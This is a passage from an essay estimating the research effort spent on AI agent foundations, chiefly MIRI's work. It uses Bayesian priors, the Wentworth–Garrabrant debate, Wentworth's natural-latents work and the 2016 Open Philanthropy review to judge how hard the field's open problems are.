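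Both steps could be badly wrong, because a search hit is only weak evidence of what a paper is about and the time per paper is an assumption. The archive also lacks much of what computer scientists and economists have written on the subject, and including that work would raise the figure.

A different calculation gives a similar answer. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, holds about 2.86 million books and articles. Its bibliography has 5,906 topics, though only half a million entries have been assigned to one so far. If every work in the index belonged to exactly one topic, the average topic would have about 480 works, or 120 to 240 researcher-years at the same rate per paper. All of MIRI's public work on agent foundations took less than half the researcher-years that an average philosophy topic would have received.

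Counting logical omniscience in full would therefore raise the total from about 135 researcher-years to about 335. If the other three subjects were the same size, the total would be over 900. Bounded rationality is probably much larger, since it is a whole branch of economics.

### Did the academics ask the same questions?

A problem is still solved if a mathematician solved it for reasons unrelated to AI. The usual reply is that academics had different questions and that they weren't looking for results anyone could use in AI. These are separate claims, and the second is weak. Löb wasn't working on AI alignment in 1955, but his theorem became a central obstacle in the theory of tiling agents. Dovetail's suggested projects for its fellows also start from academic results. One would extend a theorem from an information theory paper by Touchette and Lloyd to several time steps, and another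 would explain a theorem that A. A. Brudno published in 1983.

But the claim about different questions holds up well for logical omniscience. The first paper in PhilArchive's results is by the philosopher Declan Smithies, published in *Synthese* in 2015. Smithies writes that the best formal theories of rationality imply that a rational person must be logically omniscient, while everyday judgements about who is rational seem to imply the opposite. He argues that the two are compatible and that rationality does demand omniscience.

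Even if Smithies is completely right, an AI that has to bet on a distant digit of pi would still need a way to assign each possible digit a probability of one in ten, and to refine that estimate as it calculates further. MIRI wanted a method for handling this logical uncertainty, though Demski thinks "computational uncertainty" would have been a clearer name. Smithies wanted to know what an ideal reasoner would be like, which doesn't require a method for limited reasoners.

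We can't judge all 954 papers by one, and others on the list must come closer to MIRI's problem, since some logicians do model reasoners who can take only a limited number of steps. If one paper in ten is close enough to count, the 80 to 480 researcher-years fall to between 8 and 48. That is still comparable to several of the allied groups together, but it is no longer far larger than the middle count.

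The reply fails for Newcomb's problem. In the standard version, an open box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the player to take both. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, whatever the closed one holds. Yet people who take only the closed box nearly always leave with $1 million, and people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

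Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophers in 1969, and they have been developing rival theories of rational choice around it ever since. They disagree largely about what a player should hold fixed when working out what would happen if the player chose differently. An agent that can read its own program faces a closely related problem when choosing between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is also plausible for an AI, because people or other programs may be able to read the AI's code or run a copy of it.

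Agent foundations does add a test of its own. Demski's proposal treats a theory of choice as defective if an agent following it would, given the chance, rewrite itself to follow a different one. For example, an agent that follows a theory that recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem would do well to turn itself into a one-boxer before the predictor looks. Demski says this requirement rules out many existing decision theories. But the theories being tested are largely the philosophers' own, and both groups want to know which one is right, so the years philosophers spent on Newcomb's problem should count more or less in full.

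So the share of academic work that belongs in the wide count varies greatly by subject, and the two remaining subjects probably fall between these cases. Much of the economics of bounded rationality describes how people and companies actually choose, which is of little direct use in designing an agent. Research on self-reference includes theorems that MIRI used every day, but also much work on paradoxes and the nature of truth.

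This rough total assumes that each of the four subjects has received as much work as logical omniscience. Newcomb's problem then adds 80 to 480 researcher-years, and logical omniscience adds 8 to 48. Bounded rationality and self-reference each add 8 to 480, depending on whether a tenth of the work counts or all of it. The four subjects together add about 100 to 1,500. A central guess is about 350, assuming 200 researcher-years per subject and counting a third of the work on bounded rationality and self-reference. Including the causal-model researchers and FOCAL would change this by less than its margin of error.

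| Count | Whose work it includes | Low | High | Most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | MIRI's public agent foundations researchers | 35 | 70 | 55 |
| Middle | The narrow count plus allied theorists | 80 | 185 | 135 |
| Wide | The middle count plus academic work on the same questions | 190 | 1,700 | 500 |

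## What failure after a given effort shows about difficulty

The main problems of agent foundations are still open after about 55, 135 or 500 researcher-years, depending on whose work counts. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much harder this should make us think they are. We start with several guesses about their difficulty and assign each a probability. We multiply each probability by the chance that the problems would still be open after that much work if the guess were right, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

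### Three guesses

Suppose that a solution takes 50, 1,000 or 100,000 researcher-years on average, and that these seem equally likely at first. Suppose also that the success rate (the chance that one more researcher-year solves the problem, given that it is still unsolved) never changes. If D is the average, the chance that n researcher-years all fail is exp(−n/D). After 100 failed researcher-years, the three guesses stand like this:

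| Average effort needed | Probability at first | Chance of 100 failed years | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | 14% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 90% | 44% |
| 100,000 | 33% | 99.9% | 49% |

The guess that the problem is easy has lost most of its probability, but the other two guesses are almost equally probable. A hundred researcher-years is a tenth of what a moderately difficult problem needs on average, so about nine in ten such problems would also still be open after that much work.

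The choice of count doesn't change this result much. The hardest guess has a probability of 44% with the narrow count of 55 researcher-years, 51% with the middle count of 135, and 62% with the wide count of 500. Raising it to 95% would take about 3,000 researcher-years without success, and the top of the wide range is 1,700.

### A prior for problems of unknown difficulty

In practice, a problem's difficulty could take far more than three values. In a series of posts for the Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt discusses problems whose difficulty people don't know even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor, proving the Goldbach conjecture and writing down a concrete description of human values. As a rough test, he suggests that a problem belongs in this group if, for every number X, we would give at most a 30% chance that its difficulty lies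 between X and 10X.

For such problems he proposes a log-uniform prior, a starting belief that gives equal probability to each tenfold range of required effort. He also assumes that each problem stays entirely unsolved until the effort put into it reaches a fixed threshold, when it is completely solved. After a failure, we therefore remove the probability below the effort already spent and scale up what remains.

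A problem might need anywhere from 1 to 1,000,000 researcher-years of work. The top of that range is 10,000 people working for a century. If each of the six tenfold steps in the range is equally likely, the median is 1,000 researcher-years, and the chance that the problem needs more than 10,000 is two in six, or 33%. If the first 100 researcher-years fail to solve it, that rules out the two lowest steps. The remaining four then have a probability of 25% each, the median rises to 10,000, and the chance that the problem needs more than 10,000 rises to 50%.

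A fixed threshold is unrealistic because researchers can be lucky or unlucky. Cotton-Barratt expected that allowing for luck wouldn't change much, and here it doesn't. If the *average* effort needed has the log-uniform prior and the success rate is constant, as with the three guesses, the chance that this average is above 10,000 is 53% instead of 50%.

If z researcher-years have failed and y is the top of the range, the chance that the next researcher-year succeeds is 1/(z × ln(y/z)). For z = 100 and y = 1,000,000, that is about 1 in 920. The chance of success is about 7.5% if total effort doubles to 200 researcher-years, and 25% if it rises tenfold to 1,000.

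Nobody knows very precisely how much effort has gone into the field, but an error there has a limited effect on the estimated difficulty. If the field had put in 40 researcher-years, the chance that the problem needs more than 10,000 would be about 45%. If it had put in 400, the chance would be about 59%, which is 14 percentage points higher.

### Why the prior matters more than the count

The bottom of the range no longer affects these answers, because past effort has already exceeded it, but the top affects them a lot. After 100 failed researcher-years, the chance that the problem needs more than 10,000 is 33% if the top is 100,000 and 67% if it is 100 million. Sometimes we can set the top from a method that is slow but certain to work, when we know how much effort it would take. Agent foundations has no such method, so the choice is close to arbitrary.

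Other reasonable-looking priors disagree even more. MIRI's 2013 announcement *New Paper* describes an attempt by Benya Fallenstein of MIRI and Alex Mennen, a student at Berkeley, to predict when people will know how much work remains before general AI. They argued for a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail towards high values. One version of it closely matches Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2).

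If we treat each researcher-year as a trial, Laplace's rule is far too optimistic about agent foundations. After 100 failures, it gives only a 1% chance that the problem needs more than 10,000 researcher-years. Tom Davidson explains why in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), where he studies the same rule for general AI. Before any trials, the rule gives a 50% chance that the first will succeed and a 91% chance that at least one of the first ten will, which ignores what people already know about how rarely ambitious research succeeds at the first attempt.

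Davidson's alternative also uses trials, but lets us choose the chance of success on the first one, 1/N, by looking at similar projects. After n failures, the chance for the next trial is 1/(N + n/v). The number v controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, and Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. Suppose a traveller arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. With v = 1, if she first thought that the chance of rain on any day was 1/2, she should now think it is 1/12. If she first thought it was 1/50, the same ten days should lower her estimate only to 1/60, because she already thought rain was unlikely.

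Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far, so going from 100 to 101 counts for as much as going from 10,000 to 10,100. Davidson doesn't think a single researcher-year makes a sensible trial. If the number of researchers kept growing exponentially, that definition would concentrate the probability of success in a short period. After a thousand years of growing but fruitless effort, it would also leave us as hopeful about the coming year as we were before.

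The definition comes from the economist Charles Jones's model of research, in which technology improves at a rate of δLA^φ, where A is its present level, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if past progress makes further progress easier, and negative if it makes it harder. As long as φ is below 1, which twentieth-century data support, A is proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total researcher-years so far. Every 1% increase in R therefore improves technology by a fixed percentage. Davidson adds the assumption that each such improvement has the same unknown chance of bringing success. A model of whole industries may not suit a field with a few dozen people, but it gives at least some reason to expect diminishing returns.

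To apply this to agent foundations, we start counting at one researcher-year and set the first-trial probability so that the first tenfold increase has a one-in-six chance of success, as in the log-uniform example. With v = 1, the chance that the problem is still open after k tenfold increases is 5/(5 + k). At the start, the chance that the problem needs more than 10,000 researcher-years is 5/9, or 56%. After 100 researcher-years without success, it is 7/9, or 78%. The result is higher than with the log-uniform prior because Davidson's distribution has no upper end. Davidson recommends a log-uniform distribution when the end-point is known.

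The table shows the chance that the problem needs more than 10,000 researcher-years, for different priors and amounts of failed effort.

| Starting belief | After 40 | After 100 | After 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, one researcher-year per trial | 0.4% | 1% | 4% |
| Log-uniform, 1 to 100,000 | 29% | 33% | 42% |
| Log-uniform, 1 to 1 million | 45% | 50% | 59% |
| Log-uniform, 1 to 100 million | 63% | 67% | 74% |
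| Semi-informative, one 1% increase per trial | 73% | 78% | 84% |

A tenfold error in the count changes the answer by at most 14 percentage points, but changing the prior can move it from 1% to 78%. Without Laplace's rule, which has an obvious fault, the answers still range from 33% to 78%.

Some of these priors also assume that the problem has a solution. If we start with a 20% chance that it has none and give the other 80% to the log-uniform prior up to a million researcher-years, 100 researcher-years without a solution raise the 20% to 27%.

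It is better to base a prior on similar problems than on an assumption of ignorance. Davidson reports that AI Impacts looked at notable mathematical conjectures, which it hadn't selected for difficulty, and found that an open one had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. At that rate, 86% of such conjectures would still be open after 25 years. So an agent foundations problem that people have worked on since 2001 has not been open for unusually long, at least by the standards of human mathematics. But the comparison is loose, because a conjecture already has a precise statement, while much of the work in agent foundations is to find one.

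### Do researcher-years add up?

All of these calculations treat ten people working for ten years as equal to a hundred people working for one. Nate Soares challenges this in the forum post *A note about differential technological development*. In his simplified example, aligning a general AI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Researchers can divide 900 of those into five-year pieces and work on many at once. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years no matter how many people help, so even an enormous field would need at least 25 years.

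Soares's clearest example of work that has to happen in sequence is developing a theoretical understanding of minds and optimisation. Researchers may need to build on slightly wrong concepts for years before a younger generation sees the errors in them. One commenter on the post agreed that mathematics and theory are "almost uniquely serial among human activities", and contrasted them with engineering, which speeds up greatly in wartime. Another replied that this is because nobody yet knows what a solution would involve even in principle, and that once somebody does, many engineers could work on it in parallel.

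If Soares's example is roughly right, the record is very weak evidence of how many researcher-years the problems need. MIRI began full-time technical research in 2013, so a piece of work that started then and takes 25 years would end in 2038. It would be unfinished today whether the whole problem needed 1,000 researcher-years or 100,000.

Davidson considers a definition of a trial that gives some credit for calendar time. Under this definition, the number of trials in a year is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers working that year, so each extra researcher adds less than the one before. By this measure, four people working for 25 years make about 7.5 times as many trials as 100 people working for one year. Davidson thinks the results look plausible but that this definition has a weaker theoretical basis than defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total.

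But a field can sometimes go faster with more groups even when the work within each project is sequential. The allied groups mostly follow separate ideas, and only one of them has to succeed. If every idea takes exactly 40 years to work out, ten groups finish no sooner than one. If instead each group has the same small chance of success every year, with an average wait of 40 years, the first of ten independent groups succeeds after four years on average. Ten times the effort then cuts the wait to a tenth, even though the groups never help one another. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since people can find a new idea by luck but still need time to develop it.

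In Soares's example, hiring more researchers does little to shorten the wait. The more sequential the work is, the less we can learn from the failure so far, and the less suddenly adding researchers would help.

### Does the success rate stay constant?

A constant success rate means the first month of research is as likely to solve the problem as any later month. This can't be right if a solution has several parts that depend on one another. Suppose each of the three guesses about difficulty describes a problem with ten equal steps, which researchers must complete in order. A moderate problem then needs 100 researcher-years per step on average. The chance of finishing all ten steps in the first 100 researcher-years is about one in nine million.

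After 100 researcher-years without success, the probability that the problem is easy falls to about 0.2%, and moderate and very hard have almost exactly 50% each. After 500, moderate still has 49%, compared with 38% when the success rate is constant. Sequential steps therefore make failure stronger evidence that a problem isn't easy, but weaker evidence about whether it is moderate or very hard.

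Davidson found that this difference fades when we don't know how many steps remain. Models in which general AI takes several steps gave a much lower chance of success in the early years than the simple model. After about 50 years, the two estimates were within a factor of two of each other, because by then only one step might be left. This result depends on giving both models the same chance of success over the first century. Agent foundations has had about 25 years, with few people working on it for most of that time, so the difference may still matter.

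The success rate can also be low because researchers have chosen a bad approach. Nicholas Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) studies a researcher who knows neither how hard a problem is nor which approaches could work. Work on a good approach succeeds at a rate that depends on the problem's difficulty, while work on a flawed one never succeeds. Failure may therefore mean that the problem is hard or that the approach is flawed.

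Failure is much weaker evidence that a problem is hard if the approach itself may have been bad. Suppose that a good approach takes an average of 50 researcher-years to succeed if the problem is easy and 1,000 if it is hard, and that the two are equally likely at the start. If we know that the approach is good, 100 failed researcher-years raise the probability of "hard" from 50% to 87%. If the approach has an even chance of being good, they raise it to 63%.

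Beyond a certain point, more failure lowers the probability that the problem is hard. After 1,000 failed researcher-years on the same approach, that probability falls to 58%, and after 5,000 it returns to about 50%. By then the approach is almost certainly flawed, and work on a flawed approach provides no information about the problem. If researchers had divided the first 100 years equally among three independent approaches, the probability would be 69%. Failure is therefore somewhat more informative when researchers have tried different approaches, as they have to some extent in agent foundations.

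Wu also finds that a researcher in this position should sometimes return to approaches they gave up earlier. When a second approach also fails, it becomes more likely that the problem is hard, and that the first approach was good but needed more time. A researcher who already knows how hard the problem is should never go back.

### Is "solved" a yes-or-no matter?

Neither Cotton-Barratt's threshold nor Davidson's trials allow for partial success. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's model, complained that there is no clear-cut "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could sensibly estimate. The commenter also suggested that an outcome might be general AI only to some degree. A theory of agency could likewise be good enough for some purposes but not others.

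Agent foundations has several main problems, but dividing the work among them doesn't change the chance that they all remain unsolved, as long as they are equally hard and the success rate is constant. If researchers divided 135 researcher-years equally among five problems, each received 27. The chance that all five remain unsolved is exp(−27/D) raised to the fifth power, which is exp(−135/D), the same as for one problem after 135 researcher-years.

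We could learn more about a problem's difficulty from partial results than from the fact that it is still open. Cotton-Barratt is cautious about them, because one part of a problem may contain nearly all of its difficulty. A team that has answered nine of ten sub-questions may have done 90% of the work or only 1% of it.

His method also requires that people would recognise a solution. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right to doubt this, the lack of an accepted solution is weaker evidence that the problems are hard, since a correct idea might have failed to convince anyone.

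### What optimists and pessimists can conclude

With the log-uniform prior up to a million, 100 failed researcher-years double the odds that a problem needs more than 10,000. The wide count of 500 triples them. After 100 failed researcher-years, someone who started with a probability of 10% should go up to 18%, and someone who started with 80% should go up to 89%. They still disagree about as strongly as before, so most of their disagreement must come from what they believed at the start. Davidson similarly concluded that past failure to build general AI couldn't by itself justify a very low probability of success in the near future. Anyone with such a low estimate would need to have expected from the outset that the task would take hundreds or thousands of years.

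Pessimists are right that the problems weren't easy. Anybody who expected a handful of people to solve them within a decade or two was wrong, and should now expect the remaining work to take much longer than they first thought. But the failure alone doesn't show that the problems need tens of thousands of researcher-years.

The small size of the past effort is no reason to expect quick success from a larger one, though optimists can say that a few thousand researcher-years might be enough. Under the same log-uniform prior, going from 135 researcher-years to 1,350 would have about a 26% chance of solving a problem. This would cost roughly $300 million to $460 million at Open Philanthropy's 2016 estimate of the cost per researcher. It would also require far more suitable people than MIRI found, and the 26% figure assumes that their work would be cumulative.

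The pessimistic commenter gave the open problems a 25% chance of being solved after a century of work. Under this model, the chance is 48% if a field of 100 people works for that century, adding 10,000 researcher-years. To justify 25%, the commenter needs other evidence, such as a judgement about how far the existing research has got.

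## Whether the work was aimed at the problem

The calculations so far give every researcher-year at MIRI full weight. John Wentworth, who works on natural abstraction with David Lorell, thinks that is too much. In December 2021 he posted the first of his yearly research plans and gave it a better than even chance of working before AI became dangerous. MIRI had spent years on similar problems without solving them, which was an obvious objection to his plan. Wentworth replied that MIRI had mostly asked slightly different questions.

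Wentworth wants a theory of anything that behaves like an agent, such as a person, a cat, a market, a neural network, or the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards food. He thought MIRI's researchers had mainly wanted to know how to build an AI with particular properties, such as goals that stay the same when it rewrites itself. If he is right, their slow progress is only weak evidence about how hard the general theory is to develop.

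### Wentworth's examples

Scott Garrabrant disagreed in the comments, and Wentworth answered by going through MIRI's work piece by piece. He began with the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. Wentworth could see a general theory of agency behind some of them, especially those on probability and utility, but most are about how people's thinking goes wrong and how they can change their minds.

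Wentworth's clearest example was tiling agents. He sees an agent that copies itself as the simplest possible model of evolution. He would start with perfect copying, add small errors, and check the result against how real organisms evolve. MIRI's researchers instead studied proof systems that prove things about their successors. That approach suits an AI that modifies itself, but it is a poor starting point for understanding bacteria.

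He had a similar complaint about agents that choose by searching for proofs, like the one with the two bills. He accepted that MIRI used proofs largely because they require few assumptions about what an agent is made of. But he doubted these models would fit a bacterium, and he thought theorists already had enough special cases of this kind to start on the general theory.

Wentworth rated logical induction, MIRI's 2016 approach to giving probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, more highly. He thought its central criterion probably would apply to a bacterium, though it would add little to what older theorems about consistent choice already imply. He saw it as useful mainly for agents that reason about themselves. *Embedded Agency* came closest to what he wanted, but Garrabrant had started from the problems MIRI was already studying and tried to explain why they mattered. Wentworth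 would have started by looking for what many different kinds of agent have in common.

None of this was meant as an attack. Wentworth called some of the work brilliant and MIRI the best organisation in the field.

### Garrabrant's reply

Garrabrant thought that all three periods of MIRI's research had been about agency in general. He saw the proof-searching agents as evidence for this. Researchers who cared about one specific type of agent would have rejected them, because real agents look nothing like them. MIRI kept them because it could prove things about them. Geneticists study fruit flies for a similar reason. The flies breed quickly, and much of what is true of them is true of other animals.

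He did concede some bias. MIRI's papers were more about AI than the ideas behind them were, although he believed *Embedded Agency* hadn't mentioned AI at all before editing. Early researchers may also have thought too much about single, unified agents and too little about systems with many separate parts.

Garrabrant also tried to put Wentworth's case in its best form, suggesting that perhaps MIRI wanted to know how agents should reason and Wentworth wanted to know how they do. Wentworth's example of the difference was the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of your money to stake on a favourable bet. In a suitable environment it describes successful agents very well, because over many bets those who follow it tend to end up richer than those who don't, even though Abram Demski had argued that rationality doesn't require anyone to follow it. Wentworth thought that theorists who ask only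 what is rational would miss facts like this, and he knew of no important principle they would miss by starting from how agents behave.

### Counting MIRI's years at half

Garrabrant then proposed, as a compromise, that Wentworth should learn at least as much from MIRI's lack of progress as if MIRI had worked on exactly his problem for half as long. Garrabrant's average of four researchers over ten years would then count as 20 researcher-years instead of 40. He added that even this wasn't a lot of evidence. Wentworth replied that it all sounded right.

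Garrabrant's minimum was to count half of the 40 researcher-years. If he is right that the target was the same all along, all 40 should count. The same compromise of counting at least half gives at least 27 or 28 of the 55 researcher-years in the central estimate for MIRI's whole history.

A discount of this size barely changes the estimate of difficulty. With the log-uniform prior up to a million researcher-years, the chance that the problem needs more than 10,000 researcher-years is 47% after 55 failed ones and 44% after half that many. If only five of the 55 had been aimed at the problem, the chance would still be 38%. The discount has even less effect on the estimate from the middle count, because it doesn't apply to the allied theorists. That count falls from 135 to about 108, and the chance falls from 52% to 50%.

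Discounting MIRI's work makes sense if the problem is the general theory of agency, but not if it is tiling agents, which MIRI's researchers worked on directly. Wentworth's objection is that they tackled tiling agents too early. He expects any real solution to depend on the general theory, and said he would be very suspicious of one found without it. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) he gave a more concrete reason. To recognise a bacterium that copies itself in a simulation of physics, a theorist first has to define what makes one thing a copy of another, when no two bacteria match atom for atom. Wentworth thought that this was about 80% of the problem. If so, MIRI worked on the right problem with a poor approach, which in Nicholas Wu's model makes its failure weaker evidence that the problem is hard.

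The two ended by endorsing each other's research and largely agreeing on what to do next. Their main remaining disagreement was about self-reference. Garrabrant suggested that Wentworth was studying agents in general, while MIRI studied the narrower class of agents that reason about themselves. Wentworth expected self-reference to be important once an AI begins to improve itself, but he thought it would become much easier after theorists understood simpler matters, such as abstraction. He admitted that the many impossibility results in logic and computing were good reasons to expect the opposite. He said he would work much more as MIRI had if he believed self-reference was the main obstacle.

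Garrabrant wasn't sure that even a bacterium is free of self-reference. It behaves as if some process had searched for the best actions for that same process to choose, although nothing inside the bacterium does this search. Wentworth answered that a human, unlike a bacterium, also has an explicit model of itself.

How much to discount MIRI's work therefore depends on whether self-reference is the main obstacle to a theory of agency, which researchers haven't settled. If it is, MIRI was working on the right problem and its years of work should count in full.

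### Three teams in a row

MIRI's staff changed almost completely between its three periods, which might justify discounting the effort further. If each team had to start again, MIRI made three separate attempts instead of one long one. The largest, under Garrabrant, took 22 to 41 researcher-years according to the staff lists. A problem that needs 50 researcher-years of connected work by one team could have remained unsolved after all three.

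Garrabrant used the same fact to argue against a discount. He and his predecessors worked in quite different ways, but he thought they had all ended up with roughly the same target. He thought this happened because agency in general is a natural topic that people reach from many directions, not because each team had passed its questions on to the next. If he is right, MIRI's questions were probably good ones.

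Both arguments depend on how separate the teams were, and they weren't very separate. Yudkowsky was at MIRI throughout. Garrabrant and Demski had been paid associates before they joined the staff, and *Embedded Agency* grew out of the problems of Fallenstein's period. The more each team learned from the one before, the less the turnover set MIRI back, but the less their agreement about the questions counts as evidence.

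People outside MIRI provide somewhat better evidence. In *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022), Wentworth wrote that by early 2022 he, Garrabrant and Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, had all arrived at roughly the same problem, which was how to identify the concepts a mind uses and match them to things in the world. When a reader asked which of Garrabrant's writings he meant, Wentworth said Garrabrant hadn't published much on it yet.

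The *Natural abstractions* entry in the Shallow Review catalogue now lists a paper on levels of abstraction by Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and others, and a theory of concepts by Eisenstat, alongside the work of Wentworth and Lorell. But these theorists read the same forum, and Wentworth had discussed the subject with Garrabrant in person, so they didn't reach the subject independently either.

In 2021 Garrabrant also thought it plausible that Wentworth's questions would get much more attention in the next decade than in the last, even after adjusting for the quality of the researchers. Almost halfway through that decade, MIRI's team has closed, and the catalogue estimates only 1 to 10 FTEs for natural abstraction.

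### Wentworth's forecast

Another reason Wentworth thought MIRI's aim was the trouble was that he had worked directly on a general theory of agency and found it tractable. He expected fairly fast progress and predicted that in about five years, around December 2026, the field would have a workable paradigm, meaning that researchers would know which questions to ask and have the tools to answer them. He based the five-year figure on the rate of progress at the time and a gut feeling.

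His yearly updates contain several more forecasts, some with earlier dates. In 2022 he said he had privately estimated that the whole plan would take eight years, about three for the core concepts of agent foundations and five to make the theory work in practice, with some overlap.

| What Wentworth expected | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient algorithms for finding abstractions, ready to demonstrate | First half of 2022 | He didn't have them |
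| Alignment researchers mostly working to decode the internal language of neural networks (40% likely) | End of 2023 or 2024 | By the end of 2024 he had largely given up hope of a paradigm soon |
| Core concepts of agent foundations worked out | About the end of 2024 | A year later he was still looking for the next major step |
| A workable paradigm | About December 2026 | None by the end of 2025 |

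Wentworth reported the first miss himself. He and a colleague had tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, which basically hadn't worked. A more limited version worked quite well in a neural network that generates images. He had also spent more time than planned on conferences and on training other people. The theoretical work was going faster than he had expected and the practical work slightly slower. He recognised that this can be a sign of a theory losing touch with reality, but he wasn't very worried at that point.

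By the end of 2024, he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%, but he was still pleased with the theory. He said that he and Lorell had got much further than he would have expected in 2020 from himself and one other person.

### Natural latents

Most of that theory concerns what Wentworth and Lorell call natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one mind can be sure that its concepts translate into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a hidden variable, or latent, but the two latents may be different. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

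- Mediation: given Λ, the observations are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: Alice could work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

For example, let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of two distant parts of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Either part is enough to work out the temperature. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one part by studying the other, so the temperature is a natural latent. If X₁ and X₂ are instead single rolls of a loaded die, the die's bias is not a natural latent, because one roll reveals very little about it.

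If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent always determines it, as long as Bob's meets the mediation condition. The reasoning is short:

1. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so it must contain all the information they share.
2. Alice could work out her latent from either one, so her latent is part of that shared information.
3. Bob's latent therefore contains everything in Alice's.

Natural latents are also the only latents with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. Alice must then be able to work out her latent from X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so she must be able to work it out from either variable alone, which is the redundancy condition.

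The theorem holds approximately when its two conditions are only approximately true, a case that Wentworth's earlier mathematics of abstraction handled badly. But it assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions. Wentworth had found in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that the guarantee can fail when their predictions agree only roughly, as the predictions of any two real minds would. Many sets of observations also have no natural latent.

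Extending the theory has been slow. Wentworth and Lorell also use a looser definition, in which X₁ must contain as much information about the latent as X₁ and X₂ together, but needn't determine it. They conjectured that whenever a latent of this looser kind exists, a strict one does too, with errors of similar size. They offered a bounty for a proof and spent most of four months on the problem themselves. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* they announced a proof, but one step was invalid and they couldn't repair it. A new proof followed a year later.

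Other researchers worked on the conjecture part-time and hadn't proved it either when they wrote *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. Less than two months after a related theorem was published, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that it was wrong. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Lorell (2025) proved a replacement by measuring the errors differently, but wasn't sure that the new measure was the right one.

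In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth describes natural latents as a major foothold and says he and Lorell don't yet know what the next one will look like. The theory can identify the variables that belong in a high-level description of a gas, for instance, but it doesn't give the law that connects them or explain how a mind would represent them.

Readers of the update disagreed about how much progress this was. One thought Wentworth and Lorell had jumped from a few examples to a general theory, a mistake Francis Bacon criticised in the followers of Aristotle. Another guessed that 10,000 people in history had contributed about as much to our understanding of concepts as the pair had, but was open to a figure of 1,000. The first reader thought 10,000 was far too high and considered Wentworth one of the best philosophers of alignment.

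The missed forecasts weaken the case for discounting MIRI's years of work. If MIRI progressed slowly mainly because of what it aimed at, people who aimed directly at the general theory should have done much better. Wentworth and Lorell have a clear result about abstraction, but they have put in about seven researcher-years between them since the forecast and still have no paradigm.

Suppose that in 2021 someone gave Wentworth's view a 50% chance of being right, and put the chance of a paradigm within five years at 50% if he was right and 5% if he was wrong. If no paradigm has appeared by the end of 2026, that person should lower the chance that he is right from 50% to about 34%. The drop is modest because Wentworth's effort has also been small.

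## What the effort produced

A count of researcher-years doesn't show whether an open problem is nearly solved or barely begun. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was considering a large grant to MIRI and found its research unusually hard to judge, so it organised a long review of MIRI's recent results to find out how much progress they represented.

### The 2016 review

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy four papers and one unpublished result, all from the previous 18 months. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* was about how a theorem-proving program can reason about programs like itself, and everything else was about logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano, and two of them read each paper closely. It also commissioned reviews from eight outside academics, seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk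 at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The advisers and grant-makers then met for a day to compare impressions.

The advisers generally doubted that solving these problems would be crucial for AI safety, especially if people built very powerful AI with deep learning within 20 years. That opinion concerns the value of a solution rather than the difficulty of finding one. Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summed up the advisers' impression by comparing everything they had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more.

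MIRI's staff lists for January 2015 to June 2016, roughly the months under review, show 6 to 8.5 researcher-years of agent foundations work. If that work produced one to three student-years of results, each researcher-year produced about as much as one-eighth to one-half of a student-year.

This comparison is a little unfair, since four of the researchers had only joined during 2015 and the team also did work that nobody reviewed. If we took it at face value, MIRI's 55 researcher-years would shrink to between 6 and 28 student-years. The less productive we think MIRI was, the weaker its failure is as evidence that the problems are hard. But the estimate of difficulty would fall only slightly, much as it does when we count each MIRI year as half a year.

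### How much the reviews show

Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection of papers that leaned towards newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional hire might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that Christiano might have helped with. Soares (2016) writes in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* that his own list of the five best results included another paper, on the grain of truth problem in game theory. He thought reviewers would find it more impressive than two of the papers they were given.

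Before the reviews began, Soares also wrote down how he expected the outside academics to react.

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | Technically impressive |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unexcited, though one liked the general area |
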